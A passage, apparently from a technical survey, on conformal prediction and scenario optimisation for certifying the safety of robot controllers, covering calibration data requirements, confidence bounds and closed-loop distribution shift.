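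This accounting is more realistic than assuming that braking is always safe, since a person can walk into a robot that has stopped. But it can weaken the guarantee in a dense crowd, where certified actions are hard to find. Guo and colleagues' choice of score makes this worse. They take the square root of the summed squared errors over all tracked pedestrians, so nine pedestrians with errors of 10 centimetres each give a score of 30 centimetres, whereas the largest single error would give 10. They tested the system in simulation and on a four-legged robot, and report a favourable balance between avoiding collisions, completing the task and moving efficiently, compared with the other methods they tried.

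### Uncertainty in the robot's own motion

The margins so far cover errors about other agents. The same calibration can cover errors about the system that the controller is steering. Vlahakis, Lindemann and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-free Optimal Control of Linear Stochastic Systems*, consider a linear system with known matrices A and B and noise w of unknown distribution:

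x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t).

Like Hewing and Zeilinger, they split the state into a planned part z and an error e. The input is v + Ke, where v is the planned input and K is the feedback gain. The error then follows

e(t+1) = (A + BK) e(t) + w(t),

so the designer can again compute it in advance, here from recorded noise.

The score of a noise sequence is the largest distance between the actual and planned states at any step. The conformal threshold of these scores is the radius of a tube around the planned trajectory, and the actual state stays inside the tube for the whole task with probability at least 95%. A second score, the largest size of the feedback input Ke, determines how much input the designer must reserve for feedback. The planner then tightens the state limits to leave room for the tube and the input limits to leave room for the feedback.

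Earlier tube methods fixed the feedback gain K beforehand, while Vlahakis and colleagues choose it from data. Strong feedback narrows the tube but uses more input. Because the two thresholds depend on K in a complicated way, they use a genetic algorithm to search for the K that minimises a weighted sum of the thresholds on a training set. They then compute the final thresholds from separate calibration sequences.

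In one example, a system with two states and one input runs for 100 steps. The state must stay within a disk of radius 3.16 and the input between −1 and 1, each with 95% probability over the whole run. The design used 100 noise sequences to choose K and another 100 for calibration. The tube had a radius of 0.58, which left a disk of radius 2.58 for the planned state. The controller reserved 0.13 of input for feedback, which left 0.87 for the planned input. In 10,000 new runs, the state limit held in 99.11% and the input limits in all of them.

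The failure rate of 0.89% is well below 5%, partly because the state can leave the tube without breaking a limit. The planned state is usually some way from the edge of its permitted disk, so only a large error in the wrong direction can cause a violation.

A second design calibrates the noise instead of the error. It fits an ellipsoid to the training noise, scales it to contain whole noise sequences with 95% probability, and then computes a feedback gain together with a region that the error can't leave while the noise stays inside the ellipsoid. This took 37 seconds, compared with five minutes for the genetic algorithm. No run violated any limit, but the design was more conservative. The feedback reserve rose to 0.44, which left the planner only about half of the input range.

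The conformal method takes less computing time than scenario optimisation. A scenario program for the same task would need at least 5,739 scenarios for 99.9% confidence and take more than an hour to solve, while calibrating with 5,739 sequences takes about four seconds. However, the guarantee from 100 calibration sequences is only marginal. A 95% bound with 99.9% confidence would need at least 135 calibration sequences, even with the largest score as the threshold. Vlahakis and colleagues leave replanning to future work, so the tube is used with a single plan for the whole task.

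### Margins for a learned model of the dynamics

Engineers who fit a neural network to the robot's dynamics can treat the network's error as the noise w. Suppose they record many runs and score each by its largest one-step error. If the conformal threshold C for these scores is two centimetres, there is a 95% probability that every one-step error in a new run stays below two centimetres, provided the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones.

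Errors accumulate when the planner looks several steps ahead, because each prediction starts from the previous one. If the network can magnify a difference in its starting state by at most a factor M per step, the prediction k steps ahead misses by at most

C (1 + M + M² + … + Mᵏ⁻¹).

For M = 1.1 and C = 2 centimetres, the bound is 12 centimetres after five steps and 1.15 metres after 20. If feedback shrinks differences so that M = 0.8, the bound never exceeds 10 centimetres, however long the horizon is. The gain K in the tube method also shrinks differences.

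The engineers could also calibrate the error at each horizon directly by feeding the recorded inputs into the network and comparing the predicted state after k steps with the measured one. This usually gives smaller margins because it avoids the worst-case factor M, which assumes that every error pushes in the same direction. But the margins apply only to input sequences like the recorded ones.

A robot that replans can combine a margin for error in its own predicted position with one for error in the pedestrian's. Let C_r bound the robot's one-step error throughout the run with a probability of 97.5%, and let C_p do the same for the pedestrian's. If the robot plans to stay at least 0.5 + C_r + C_p metres from the pedestrian's forecast position, the run is safe with a probability of at least 95%, by Boole's inequality. With 2,000 calibration trajectories and one score per trajectory for each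 bound, C_r and C_p would each be the 1,951st smallest of their scores.

The condition on the data is harder to meet for the robot's own dynamics than for the pedestrian. In the linear example, the noise has the same distribution whatever the planner does. But a network's error typically depends on the state and on the input, which the controller chooses. The optimiser may also favour manoeuvres that the network's errors make look better than they are. Calibration data collected with a slow, careful controller are therefore a poor guide to the network's errors under a fast one, even on the same robot.

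### Correcting a learned policy

Some robots have no planner to which engineers could add a margin, because a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) maps observations directly to control inputs. In *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) add a second network that adjusts these control inputs without changing the policy.

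At each step, a network forecasts the positions of the other agents for the next seven steps. The system then simulates what the policy would do over those steps. The filter network receives the forecasts, the conformal thresholds and the simulated trajectory. It outputs seven new control inputs, and the robot applies the first. The designers train the filter to keep the robot close to the policy's trajectory while maintaining the required distance, including the conformal margin, from every forecast position.

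The conformal margin has a weaker role in the trained filter than in MPC. An MPC optimiser checks the constraint every time it plans, whereas the filter is penalised for violating it during training and nothing enforces it once the robot is running. Strawn and colleagues' safety guarantee assumes that the trained filter satisfies the constraint. They acknowledge that it may not do so exactly.

They tested the filter in simulation with 1,000 runs for each number of agents. The results with four other agents were:

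| Controller | Collisions | Runs that timed out | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
| Learned policy with filter | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
| ORCA | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
| ORCA with filter | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

For the learned policy, the filter cut collisions by about 80% and made trips about 10% longer. When ORCA controlled the robot, it was already cautious, and the filter mainly reduced timeouts. With Gaussian margins, the intervals contained all the outcomes, compared with 99% for conformal margins, but the robot kept further away from the others and took 10.1 seconds.

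The theorem holds only if the other agents do not react to the robot, but in the simulator they do. Strawn and colleagues checked the effect of this by grouping test trajectories by how close the agents came to each other. The forecast errors looked similar in the three closer groups and slightly different in the most distant group, which had less data. This is reasonable evidence that the reactions were mild in their simulator.

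The system collided in 10 of 1,000 runs, which matches the 1% target, but the calibration can't be the reason. The described method divides the 1% over 80 time steps, leaving 0.0125% per step, and a finite threshold at that level needs 7,999 calibration trajectories. With only 1,000, the thresholds would have been infinite, so the finite margins actually used must correspond to a looser level. Even setting each step's threshold to the largest recorded error would only bound the chance of exceeding a threshold during the 80 steps at 8%. The 1% is a measured result for a trained system, whose true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

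## How do the two guarantees compare, and how much data does each need?

A conformal threshold is the solution of a scenario program with one variable. Let R₁, …, R_N be the scores of the calibration trajectories, and let the only decision be a margin q:

minimise q, subject to Rᵢ ≤ q for all but the r largest scores.

With N = 2,000 and r = 99, the solution is the 1,901st smallest score, the same as the conformal threshold for α = 5%. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos proved this link in 2025 and used it to derive both the marginal and calibration-conditional guarantees from scenario theory. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the same one-variable program.

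With one decision variable (d = 1), the factor C(r + d − 1, r), which normally loosens the bound when r scenarios are discarded, equals 1. The largest remaining score is always the only support constraint, so the program can discard scenarios only in descending order of score.

Calafiore shows how to get the distribution of the violation probability V directly. For each recorded score, consider the fraction of all pedestrians who would have a larger one. If the scores vary continuously, these N fractions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and V is the (r + 1)th smallest of them. V therefore exceeds α exactly when at most r of the N fractions fall below α, so

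P{V > α} = Σ C(N,i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, r.

This is the binomial tail from the scenario theorem, now with equality. Equivalently, V has a Beta(r + 1, N − r) distribution, whose mean is (r + 1)/(N + 1).

For the robot, the true risk has a mean of 100/2,001, or 5.0%, and a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. Nearly half of all calibration sets give a true risk above 5%, and about one in 20 gives a risk above 5.8%.

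O'Sullivan and colleagues also prove the link in the other direction, deriving the scenario average from the conformal rank argument for fully supported programs. They recompute the plan with the new walk included, then score each walk by how close the plan comes to violating its constraint on that walk. The recomputed plan only just meets its constraint on exactly d walks, which share the highest score. The new walk is one of these exactly when the original plan would have failed on it, so the rank argument gives an average failure probability of d/(N + 1).

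### Thresholds with a stated confidence

To be 95% confident that the true risk is at most 5%, the engineers need the largest r for which the binomial sum is at most 0.05. With 2,000 trajectories, r is 83, which moves the threshold from the 1,901st to the 1,917th smallest score.

| Guarantee of a 5% risk | Scores discarded | Threshold | Average true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 99 | 1,901st | 5.0% |
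| With 95% confidence | 83 | 1,917th | 4.2% |
| With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 56 | 1,944th | 2.8% |

A common shortcut instead raises the target coverage by √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). O'Sullivan and colleagues quote it from the survey by Lindemann and colleagues. With 2,000 trajectories and 95% confidence, it allows 44 discards instead of 83. With the same number of trajectories and β = 10⁻⁶, it requires more than 100% coverage, so no finite threshold exists. A computer can solve the exact sum in a moment, so there is little reason to use the shortcut.

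Using a separate threshold for each time step takes more data to reach the same confidence, because Calafiore's rule for combining thresholds adds up the values of β as well as the risks. Suppose the robot has 20 thresholds with a risk of 0.25% each. Even if each threshold is the largest error recorded at its step in 2,000 trajectories, the chance that its true risk exceeds 0.25% is 0.9975²⁰⁰⁰, or 0.67%. These chances add up to 13% over the 20 steps, so the engineers can claim only 87% confidence. They would need 2,394 trajectories for 95%, compared with 59 for a single score per trajectory.

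Calafiore's simulation suggests that adding up the risks is very cautious. He drew 1,000 calibration sets of 120 runs each and built four-step prediction tubes with a certified total risk of 22%. The actual risk averaged about 6% and was below 13% in 99% of the sets. How he divided the risk over the steps had little effect on the total, but it did affect a simple planner that used the tubes. Allowing more risk at the late steps instead of the early ones let the planner raise its average input from 0.24 to 0.35, but it also raised the average probability of breaking the output limit from 0.25% to 1.7%.

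### One average for plans and thresholds

An average bound of (r + d)/(N + 1) holds for many scenario programs with d variables and r discards. Calafiore's proof extends the argument given earlier for plans without discards:

1. Add the next pedestrian's walk to the N recorded ones, and run the whole procedure, including the discarding, on all N + 1.
2. Mark the r walks that the procedure discards and the walks that determine the plan, of which there are at most d.
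3. Suppose the next pedestrian's walk has no mark. Removing it would not change the plan, so the plan from all N + 1 walks is the one the engineers already have. That plan is safe on every walk the procedure kept, including this one.
4. The plan can therefore fail on the next pedestrian only if that walk has a mark. Each of the N + 1 walks is equally likely to be the next pedestrian's, so the probability is at most (r + d)/(N + 1).

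For the robot's 40-variable plan with no discards, this is the 2.0% calculated earlier. A conformal threshold with 39 discards has the same average.

Step 3 assumes that removing an unmarked walk leaves the plan unchanged, and Calafiore notes that some discarding rules do not satisfy this. Suppose the engineers choose two margins, one for step 5 and one for step 15, and discard the one walk whose removal lowers their sum most. The largest errors are 30 and 20 centimetres at step 5, and 100, 95 and 10 centimetres at step 15, all from different walks. Discarding the walk with the 30-centimetre error lowers the sum by 10 centimetres, while discarding the one with the 100-centimetre error lowers it by only 5, so the margins become 20 and 100. The walk with the 95-centimetre error is not discarded and sets neither margin, but it still affects the result. Without it, discarding the walk with the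 100-centimetre error would have lowered the sum by 90 centimetres, and the margins would have been 30 and 10. That walk therefore needs a mark too, and the number of marked walks can exceed r + d.

For arbitrary discarding rules, O'Sullivan and colleagues multiply the average bound by C(r + d − 1, r), which gives 82% with 40 variables and a single discard. The earlier bound with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ is much more useful here because it was 10.9% even with 40 discards, which also limits the average to about 10.9%.

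### What the extra variables cost

The number of trajectories needed for a 5% target depends on how many variables the engineers set from the data. These are the minimum numbers, with nothing discarded:

| Guarantee of a 5% risk | One conformal threshold | Plan with 40 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 19 | 799 |
| With 95% confidence | 59 | about 1,010 |
| With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 270 | 1,532 |

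The scenario bound has to account for the optimiser having fitted all 40 inputs to the recorded walks. A conformal threshold is a single number, so it needs the same amount of data whether the plan has 40 inputs or 4,000. Once the engineers have the threshold, they can use any solver, cost function or route, because the region contains the pedestrian with the stated probability whatever the robot does, provided the pedestrian does not react to the robot. A scenario certificate of this kind covers only the plan that the program returned.

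In exchange, the robot has to avoid the whole region. Suppose it passes on the left. The scenario plan depends only on how far the recorded pedestrians strayed to the left, whereas the radius of a conformal disk also grows with errors to the right, forwards and backwards. If large errors are equally common to the left and right, about half of the 5% of errors allowed to fall outside the disk are to the right, where they do no harm. The engineers can avoid some of this waste by scoring only leftward errors, as long as they choose the side and the score without using the calibration data.

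They can also fit a few parameters of the region to the calibration data and count each one as a variable. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* does this, and its average bound with no discards is the number of fitted parameters divided by N + 1. For 20 radii, one per time step, a 5% bound requires 399 trajectories, the same number as 20 separate thresholds combined with Boole's inequality, since both methods use the largest error at each step. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) fits the region's shape to the decision by searching for a flat-sided region that lowers the worst-case objective over that region while keeping the coverage guarantee.

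### Using the same data twice

The calibration trajectories have to be separate from the training data. The simple conformal formula is also invalid if an optimiser has already used those trajectories to choose a plan.

Suppose a 40-variable plan is safe on 1,901 of 2,000 recorded walks. If the engineers fixed the plan before recording the walks, the 99 failures suggest a risk of about 5%. If the optimiser chose the plan using the same walks, that estimate may be too low, because the optimiser adjusted the inputs to be safe on the walks it kept. The bound on the average risk is then (99 + 40)/2,001, or 6.9%, provided the rule for discarding walks satisfies Calafiore's condition.

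Using the calibration data to choose the score can also raise the risk above its target. Suppose engineers calibrate ten equally good networks on the same trajectories and keep the one with the smallest threshold. They will tend to pick a network whose calibration errors happened to be small. If the networks' errors are independent, the average risk at a 5% target rises to about 14% with 19 calibration trajectories and to 5.8% with 2,000. In practice, networks trained on similar data make similar errors, so the increase would usually be smaller.

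The engineers can avoid this by making their choices on separate data or by applying a union bound to a short list of candidates fixed in advance. With ten candidates and 2,000 trajectories, 99.5% confidence for each candidate gives at least 95% for whichever one they choose. This reduces the number of allowed discards only slightly, from 83 to 75.

### Conformal predictive programming

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization*, combine an optimised plan with a conformal check on separate data. Let f(x, Y) measure how badly plan x violates the constraint when the uncertainty takes the value Y. For the robot, f is half a metre minus the smallest distance to the pedestrian during the run, so the plan is safe when f is at most zero. The method has two stages:

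1. Find the cheapest plan x* that satisfies the constraint on at least ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉ of K training samples.
2. Compute f(x*, Y) on L new samples and take their conformal threshold, C(x*).

The marginal guarantee is that f(x*, Y) is at most C(x*) for a new sample Y with probability at least 1 − α. If C(x*) is 0.03 metres and α is 0.05, the robot stays at least 47 centimetres from the pedestrian, rather than the required 50, with probability at least 95%. The guarantee covers the original requirement only if C(x*) is zero or less, and Zhao and colleagues expect C(x*) to be distributed around zero. The theorem does not require convexity or depend on the number of variables, because the second stage treats the plan as fixed.

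The first stage can be solved in two ways. One uses a binary variable for each sample to mark whether the plan satisfies it. The other rewrites the percentile as in the weighting method of Cleaveland and colleagues. In a test where a robot had to reach a target within five steps with 90% probability, the binary version averaged 16.8 seconds and hit its 100-second limit in 16 of 100 cases. The other version averaged 5.2 seconds and never hit the limit. Both reached the required 90%, but neither is fast enough to replan several times a second.

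Zhao and colleagues compare their method with the scenario approach on a problem with one variable and a 5% target, giving both methods 500 training samples. The scenario solutions were more conservative, as scenario theory predicts. The scenario program enforces the constraint for all 500 samples, so its average risk is 1/501, or 0.2%. Nineteen samples would have been enough to meet the 5% target. Their method leaves out 24 of the 500 samples, which gives an average risk of 25/501, or 5.0%.

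The first stage of this problem is a one-variable scenario program with discards, so scenario theory covers it without calibration data. For 50 training samples, the formula gives an average coverage of 96.1%, and the measured values were 96.3% and 96.4% with the two solvers. The comparison therefore shows the effect of discarding samples and doesn't favour either kind of guarantee. The method is more useful on non-convex problems with many variables, where the scenario bounds are loose or known only after solving.

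If C(x*) is positive, Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing new data and solving again until it is zero or less. Their theorem covers a single draw, so it does not apply to this procedure. Suppose the optimiser keeps producing plans that fail 6% of the time. With 1,000 calibration samples and a 5% target, C(x*) is zero or less if at most 49 samples fail, which happens in about 8% of draws. A plan that still fails 6% of the time will therefore pass the check after 13 attempts on average. Zhao and colleagues also mention tightening the constraint in the first stage, which avoids this problem if the engineers set the amount of tightening beforehand.

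Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *From Global to Local*, where they certify regions of states from which a learned racing-drone policy should reach its goal safely. Their method simulates runs from random states in a ball and shrinks the ball whenever a run fails, until a fresh batch contains no failures. They apply the scenario bound to this last batch and leave a certificate for the whole procedure to future work.

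Limiting the number of attempts would solve the problem in both cases. If each unsafe candidate passes with probability at most β, the chance that any unsafe one passes within M attempts is at most Mβ. For ten attempts with 1,000 fresh calibration samples each, the engineers could lower the number of failures they allow per attempt from 49 to 32. Any plan they accept then has a risk of at most 5%, with at least 95% confidence across all ten attempts.

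### Counting the failures of a finished controller

Engineers may want to certify a complete controller instead of choosing a margin. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, do this for a neural network that divides states into safe ones and ones from which a collision is unavoidable. Their example has three cars and nine state variables. They sample N states that the network classifies as safe, simulate the learned controller from each one, and count the number k of runs that end in a collision. The bound on the fraction of unsafe states is the value of α that solves

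Σ C(N,i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β, summed over i = 0, …, k.

Lin and Bansal derive the bound from both scenario theory and conformal prediction. They conclude that the two methods are equivalent, so their comparison shows no difference in the amount of data needed. They use β = 10⁻¹⁶. An earlier method could certify only sets in which no sampled run failed. Accepting a few failures lowered certified safety from 99.999% to 99.974% but increased the volume of the certified set from 0.56 to 0.81.

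O'Sullivan and colleagues object that both theorems require the number of discards to be fixed in advance, whereas k is known only after the runs. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that calibration-conditional conformal prediction, which they call training-conditional, is the wrong tool for certifying safety, and that three papers, including Lin and Bansal's, misuse it.

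Their argument concerns a score that only records whether a run was safe. The conformal region for the next run is then either "safe" or "safe or unsafe", and the second is always correct but uninformative. Suppose the engineers make 299 test runs, use the largest score as the threshold, and aim for 99% coverage with 95% confidence. If the controller fails in 2% of runs, 99.8% of such calibration sets will contain at least one failure, which makes the region "safe or unsafe". The region therefore reaches 99% coverage more often than the required 95% of the time, although the controller fails twice as often as the target allows. The theorem guarantees that the region is usually large enough, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the failure probability.

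Coppola and Mazo recommend binomial confidence intervals, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval of 1934, which are calculated from the number of failures. If none of 299 independent runs fails, the engineers can claim a failure probability of at most 1% with 95% confidence, because a controller with a higher failure probability would have less than a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance, or about 4.95%, of passing all 299.

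Coppola and Mazo's criticism of the proofs is sound, but their conclusion that the conformal theorem cannot give any confidence interval is too strong. Suppose the engineers decide in advance to claim that the failure probability is at most 1% if the region is "safe", and to claim nothing otherwise. They make the claim only if none of the 299 runs fails, so by the same calculation it is false at most 5% of the time. This is a valid, if crude, confidence interval. In Coppola and Mazo's example with two test runs, the interval is wrong for some data sets, but that is true of every confidence interval.

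Lin and Bansal solve the same equation that defines the upper Clopper–Pearson bound, so their number is valid for a set of states fixed before sampling, even though their derivation is invalid. Choosing the best of several candidate sets would require a correction, but with β = 10⁻¹⁶, even a million candidates would leave a total error probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, show how to repair the conformal derivation and what the repair costs. To allow for a failure count that is unknown beforehand, they require the conformal bound to hold for all N + 1 possible counts at once, which leaves an error probability of β/(N + 1) for each. They prove that the result is always looser than the binomial bound. For 299 runs and 95% confidence, the two bounds on the failure probability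 are:

| Failed runs | Binomial bound | Repaired conformal bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 6.2% |

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) sets its conformal error level to (k + 1)/(N + 1) in one of its proofs. This is valid if k is chosen before the test runs, but it needs correcting if k is the number of failures observed in them.

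Dietrich and colleagues point out that conformal prediction adjusts a region until it has the required coverage, whereas a binomial bound measures the error of a region that is already fixed. The robot's engineers need both, and can set the margin with a conformal threshold, then test the finished controller on the 500 held-out trajectories, counting both collisions and planner failures. If none of the 500 runs fails, the binomial bound on the failure probability is 0.6% with 95% confidence, however the engineers designed the controller, provided they do not change it after seeing the result.

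## Why do the assumptions fail once the controller is running?

Every bound so far applies to a new case from the same distribution, P, as the certification data (calibration trajectories, scenarios or test runs). The running robot meets cases from a distribution Q, which may differ from P for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as a new site or bad weather. The robot can also cause part of the difference, because its controller determines where it goes, which forecasts matter and what people see it do. This part is the closed-loop distribution shift.

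### What a shift can cost

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Once the engineers have fixed a plan or a margin, its failure on a new case is a single event. Its probability under Q therefore can't exceed its probability under P by more than this distance:

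failure probability in operation ≤ certified failure probability + TV(P, Q).

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) uses this argument for conformal prediction, and it applies in the same way to a scenario plan. The confidence 1 − β stays the same because it concerns the draw of the certification data, which still come from P.

Suppose the forecast error in one direction is Gaussian and the margin is 1.96 standard deviations, which covers 95% of the errors during calibration. If the standard deviation doubles in operation, the same margin is only 0.98 of the new standard deviation and covers about 67% of the errors, so the failure probability rises from 5% to about 33%. The total variation distance between the two Gaussians is about 32%, so the bound on the failure probability is about 37%. If the standard deviation halves instead, the distance and the bound are the same,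 but fewer than one error in 10,000 exceeds the margin. The bound stays at 37% because it has to hold for the most harmful shift of a given size, while the actual shift may do no harm.

The certification data cannot be used to estimate TV(P, Q), because they all come from P. Recording another 10,000 pedestrians would give a more precise estimate of the risk under P but would not reduce the uncertainty about the distance. Data from operation are not enough on their own either. Two samples of continuous trajectories almost never have a trajectory in common, so a direct comparison gives a distance of 1 even when both samples come from the same distribution. Any useful estimate needs further assumptions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such quantities are difficult to evaluate, particularly in high dimensions, and describes this as a serious obstacle to using conformal methods under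 shift. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025), which deals with parked electric cars that act as a shared battery, similarly states that provable guarantees for scenario certificates are extremely hard to give without some known connection between the two distributions.

The engineers can sometimes work with a smaller distance. A margin fails when the score exceeds the threshold, so a change in the trajectories matters only if it changes the scores. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the example of a robot that starts farther from obstacles than it did in the data, which may leave its errors largely unchanged. The engineers therefore need only the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that the score exceeds q, over all thresholds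 q. It is never larger than the total variation distance and often much smaller. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses it to derive coverage bounds that are generally tighter. In the Gaussian example, however, the two distances between the error-size distributions are equal.

Shifts can also add up over a run. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, the new controller changes the distribution of the next error by at most 1% in total variation. The distributions of complete 20-step runs may differ by as much as 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, so a certified 5% bound on the probability of a violation during the run would weaken to 23%.

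### When the calibration data are not exchangeable

The bound above assumes that all the calibration data come from one distribution, but recordings collected over a year may drift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound that makes no assumption about the joint distribution of the data. Let R be the list of the N calibration scores followed by the new score, and let Rⁱ be the same list after the new score and the i-th score have swapped places. The probability that the new score stays within the conformal threshold is at least

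1 − α − (1/(N + 1)) × Σ TV(R, Rⁱ), summed over i = 1, …, N.

Each calibration score contributes a term that measures how detectable its swap with the new score would be. The coverage gap, or shortfall from the target coverage, is at most the sum of these terms divided by N + 1. If the data are exchangeable, a swap leaves the distribution of the list of scores unchanged, so every term is zero. Data that are far from exchangeable as a whole can still have a small gap. In a noisy time series, for example, shuffling everything would be obvious, but swapping two values might not be.

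For independent data, each term is at most 2t − t², where t is the total variation distance between the distributions of the i-th score and the new one. Suppose 1,000 of the robot's calibration walks come from the same distribution as the next pedestrian's, and the other 1,000 come from a quieter season whose distribution is at distance t = 0.1. The gap is at most 1,000 × 0.19/2,001, or 9.5 percentage points, so a margin calibrated to fail 5% of the time fails at most 14.5% of the time. If all the calibration walks come from the same P, the simpler bound is tighter, because it adds t instead of almost 2t.

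Barber and colleagues also let the engineers give less weight to recordings that are less similar to the new case, which can shrink the gap. They acknowledge that the result means little when the distances are large, so it is useful only to someone who knows in advance roughly how the data deviate from exchangeability. Without that knowledge, even the direction of the error is uncertain, because coverage tends to fall below the target when variability grows and rise above it when variability shrinks.

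### Errors within one run are dependent

Suppose the engineers have only 100 recorded walks and pool the 20 errors from each to get 2,000 calibration scores. With 2,000 independent scores, the 1,917th smallest would give 95% confidence that the true risk is at most 5%. In the extreme case where the 20 errors from each walk are equal, the pool contains only 100 different values, and the 1,917th smallest score is the fifth largest of them. Confidence that the true risk is at most 5% is then 56% instead of 95%.

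Pooling several errors from each walk breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction needs, because errors from the same walk resemble each other more than they resemble the next pedestrian's. It also breaks the scenario proof, which multiplies the probabilities of being safe on separate scenarios and so needs the scenarios to be independent.

Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, avoid pooling data points from the same trajectory by taking one at random from each. Their monitor raises an alarm when several networks' forecasts disagree too much, and they calibrate it to a false-alarm rate of about 4% per data point. In a test, it raised at least one alarm in 13.9% of 6,230 ordinary pedestrian trajectories. Calibrating on independent points limits the error rate for a single point but not for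 a whole run.

### The new controller visits different states

Suppose the engineers fit a network to the robot's own dynamics, and its error exceeds the margin whenever the robot turns sharply at speed and never otherwise. The careful controller that collected the data made such turns in 5% of cases, so the margin fails 5% of the time in calibration. A faster controller makes them in 30% of cases, so the margin fails 30% of the time, although the robot, the network and the margin are the same. The total variation distance between the two mixes of situations is 25%, so the failure probability here equals the bound of 5% plus 25%.

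Mittal and Gupta write the probability of a state, an input and a next state as the probability of reaching that state, times the probability of choosing that input there, times the probability that the physics then gives that next state. A new controller changes the first two factors, while the physics stays the same. In scenario MPC, the stored errors then come from the wrong mix of situations, and drawing more of them does not correct the mix. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, add that a robot planning with a learned model may enter regions where it has no data.

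Pedestrian forecasts have the same problem when the network takes the robot's plan as an input. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* that the running planner then determines the network's inputs, which differ from those in the recorded data.

Mittal and Gupta measured the loss of coverage for a network that predicts what a robot arm's camera will record after each movement. They used 192 recorded movements from 15 sessions with a real arm. They sampled small movements more often for calibration and large movements more often for testing. Because they chose both distributions, they could calculate the distance between them exactly. The target coverage was 90%.

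| Total variation distance | Measured coverage | Lowest coverage the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90% |
| 24.6% | 81.6% | 65.4% |
| 46.4% | 69.0% | 43.6% |
| 63.7% | 55.0% | 26.3% |

The coverage losses are large but well short of the worst case. Mittal and Gupta produced the shift by resampling recordings, not by running a new controller, and they shifted the data along a variable strongly related to the network's error. A real change of controller could reduce coverage by more or less. Reweighting the calibration data restored coverage to about 91%, but it requires an estimate of how the calibration and shifted distributions differ.

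A controller running slightly outside its calibrated conditions may exceed its violation limit only slightly. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) calibrates a rule that decides when a learned robot policy should refrain from acting, with a 5% limit on violations. The median violation rate was 2.7% under the calibrated conditions and no more than 4.4% under three changes, such as testing on a different set of tasks. It exceeded the limit when a parameter σ went beyond its calibrated range, reaching 5.4% at σ = 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. The researchers recommend calibrating over a slightly wider range than the robot is likely to meet.

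### Other agents react to the controller

Suppose engineers record pedestrians near a robot that keeps no margin. People get out of its way, and the network learns to predict that they will. When the robot starts keeping a margin, it gives people more room and they no longer step aside, so the network makes errors that it didn't make on the recorded data.

If people react to the robot, each plan x has its own distribution of paths. This breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction requires. It also breaks the scenario program's assumption that the sampled paths come from a distribution that does not depend on x. A plan that is safe against 2,000 paths recorded around a different robot may therefore not be safe against the paths people take in response to it.

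Recalibrating with the new margin changes the margin again, which changes how people behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same effect when several agents update their margins together.

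Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, tested margins calibrated once, on data from controllers without margins. In simulations of simple vehicles crossing each other's paths, the result depended on how many of them were involved:

| Simulation | Target for misses | Measured misses | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, one with margins | 15% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Three agents, all with margins | 10% | 40.4% | 2.3% |

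With two agents, the margins were too large. The agent using them sometimes got stuck, and only 90.5% of runs succeeded, compared with about 97% for two versions that repeated the calibration under the new controller. With three agents, the margins were far too small. The targets apply to the worst error in a run for each forecast distance, but the measured miss rates count individual forecasts, which should miss less often than whole runs. This difference explains some of the caution with two agents, but it makes the 40.4% miss rate with three agents worse than it appears. Collisions were much rarer than misses, probably because a large error causes a collision only if it is in the wrong direction and the agents are close.

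Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also found very different effects in two simulations. In an encounter between a car and a pedestrian, coverage fell to nearly zero when the margins were calibrated only once. In the other simulation, a drone flew among five others trained to avoid collisions, and it had no collisions under any calibration method. The researchers attribute this to a small shift, because the other drones had trained alongside agents that already behaved cautiously.

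### The optimiser picks plans where the model is wrong

Suppose the robot can choose among 100 manoeuvres that all need the same stopping distance. The network's errors in predicting this distance are independent and Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. For a manoeuvre chosen at random, the network has a 5% probability of underestimating the distance by more than 16.4 centimetres, so the engineers use 16.4 centimetres as their margin.

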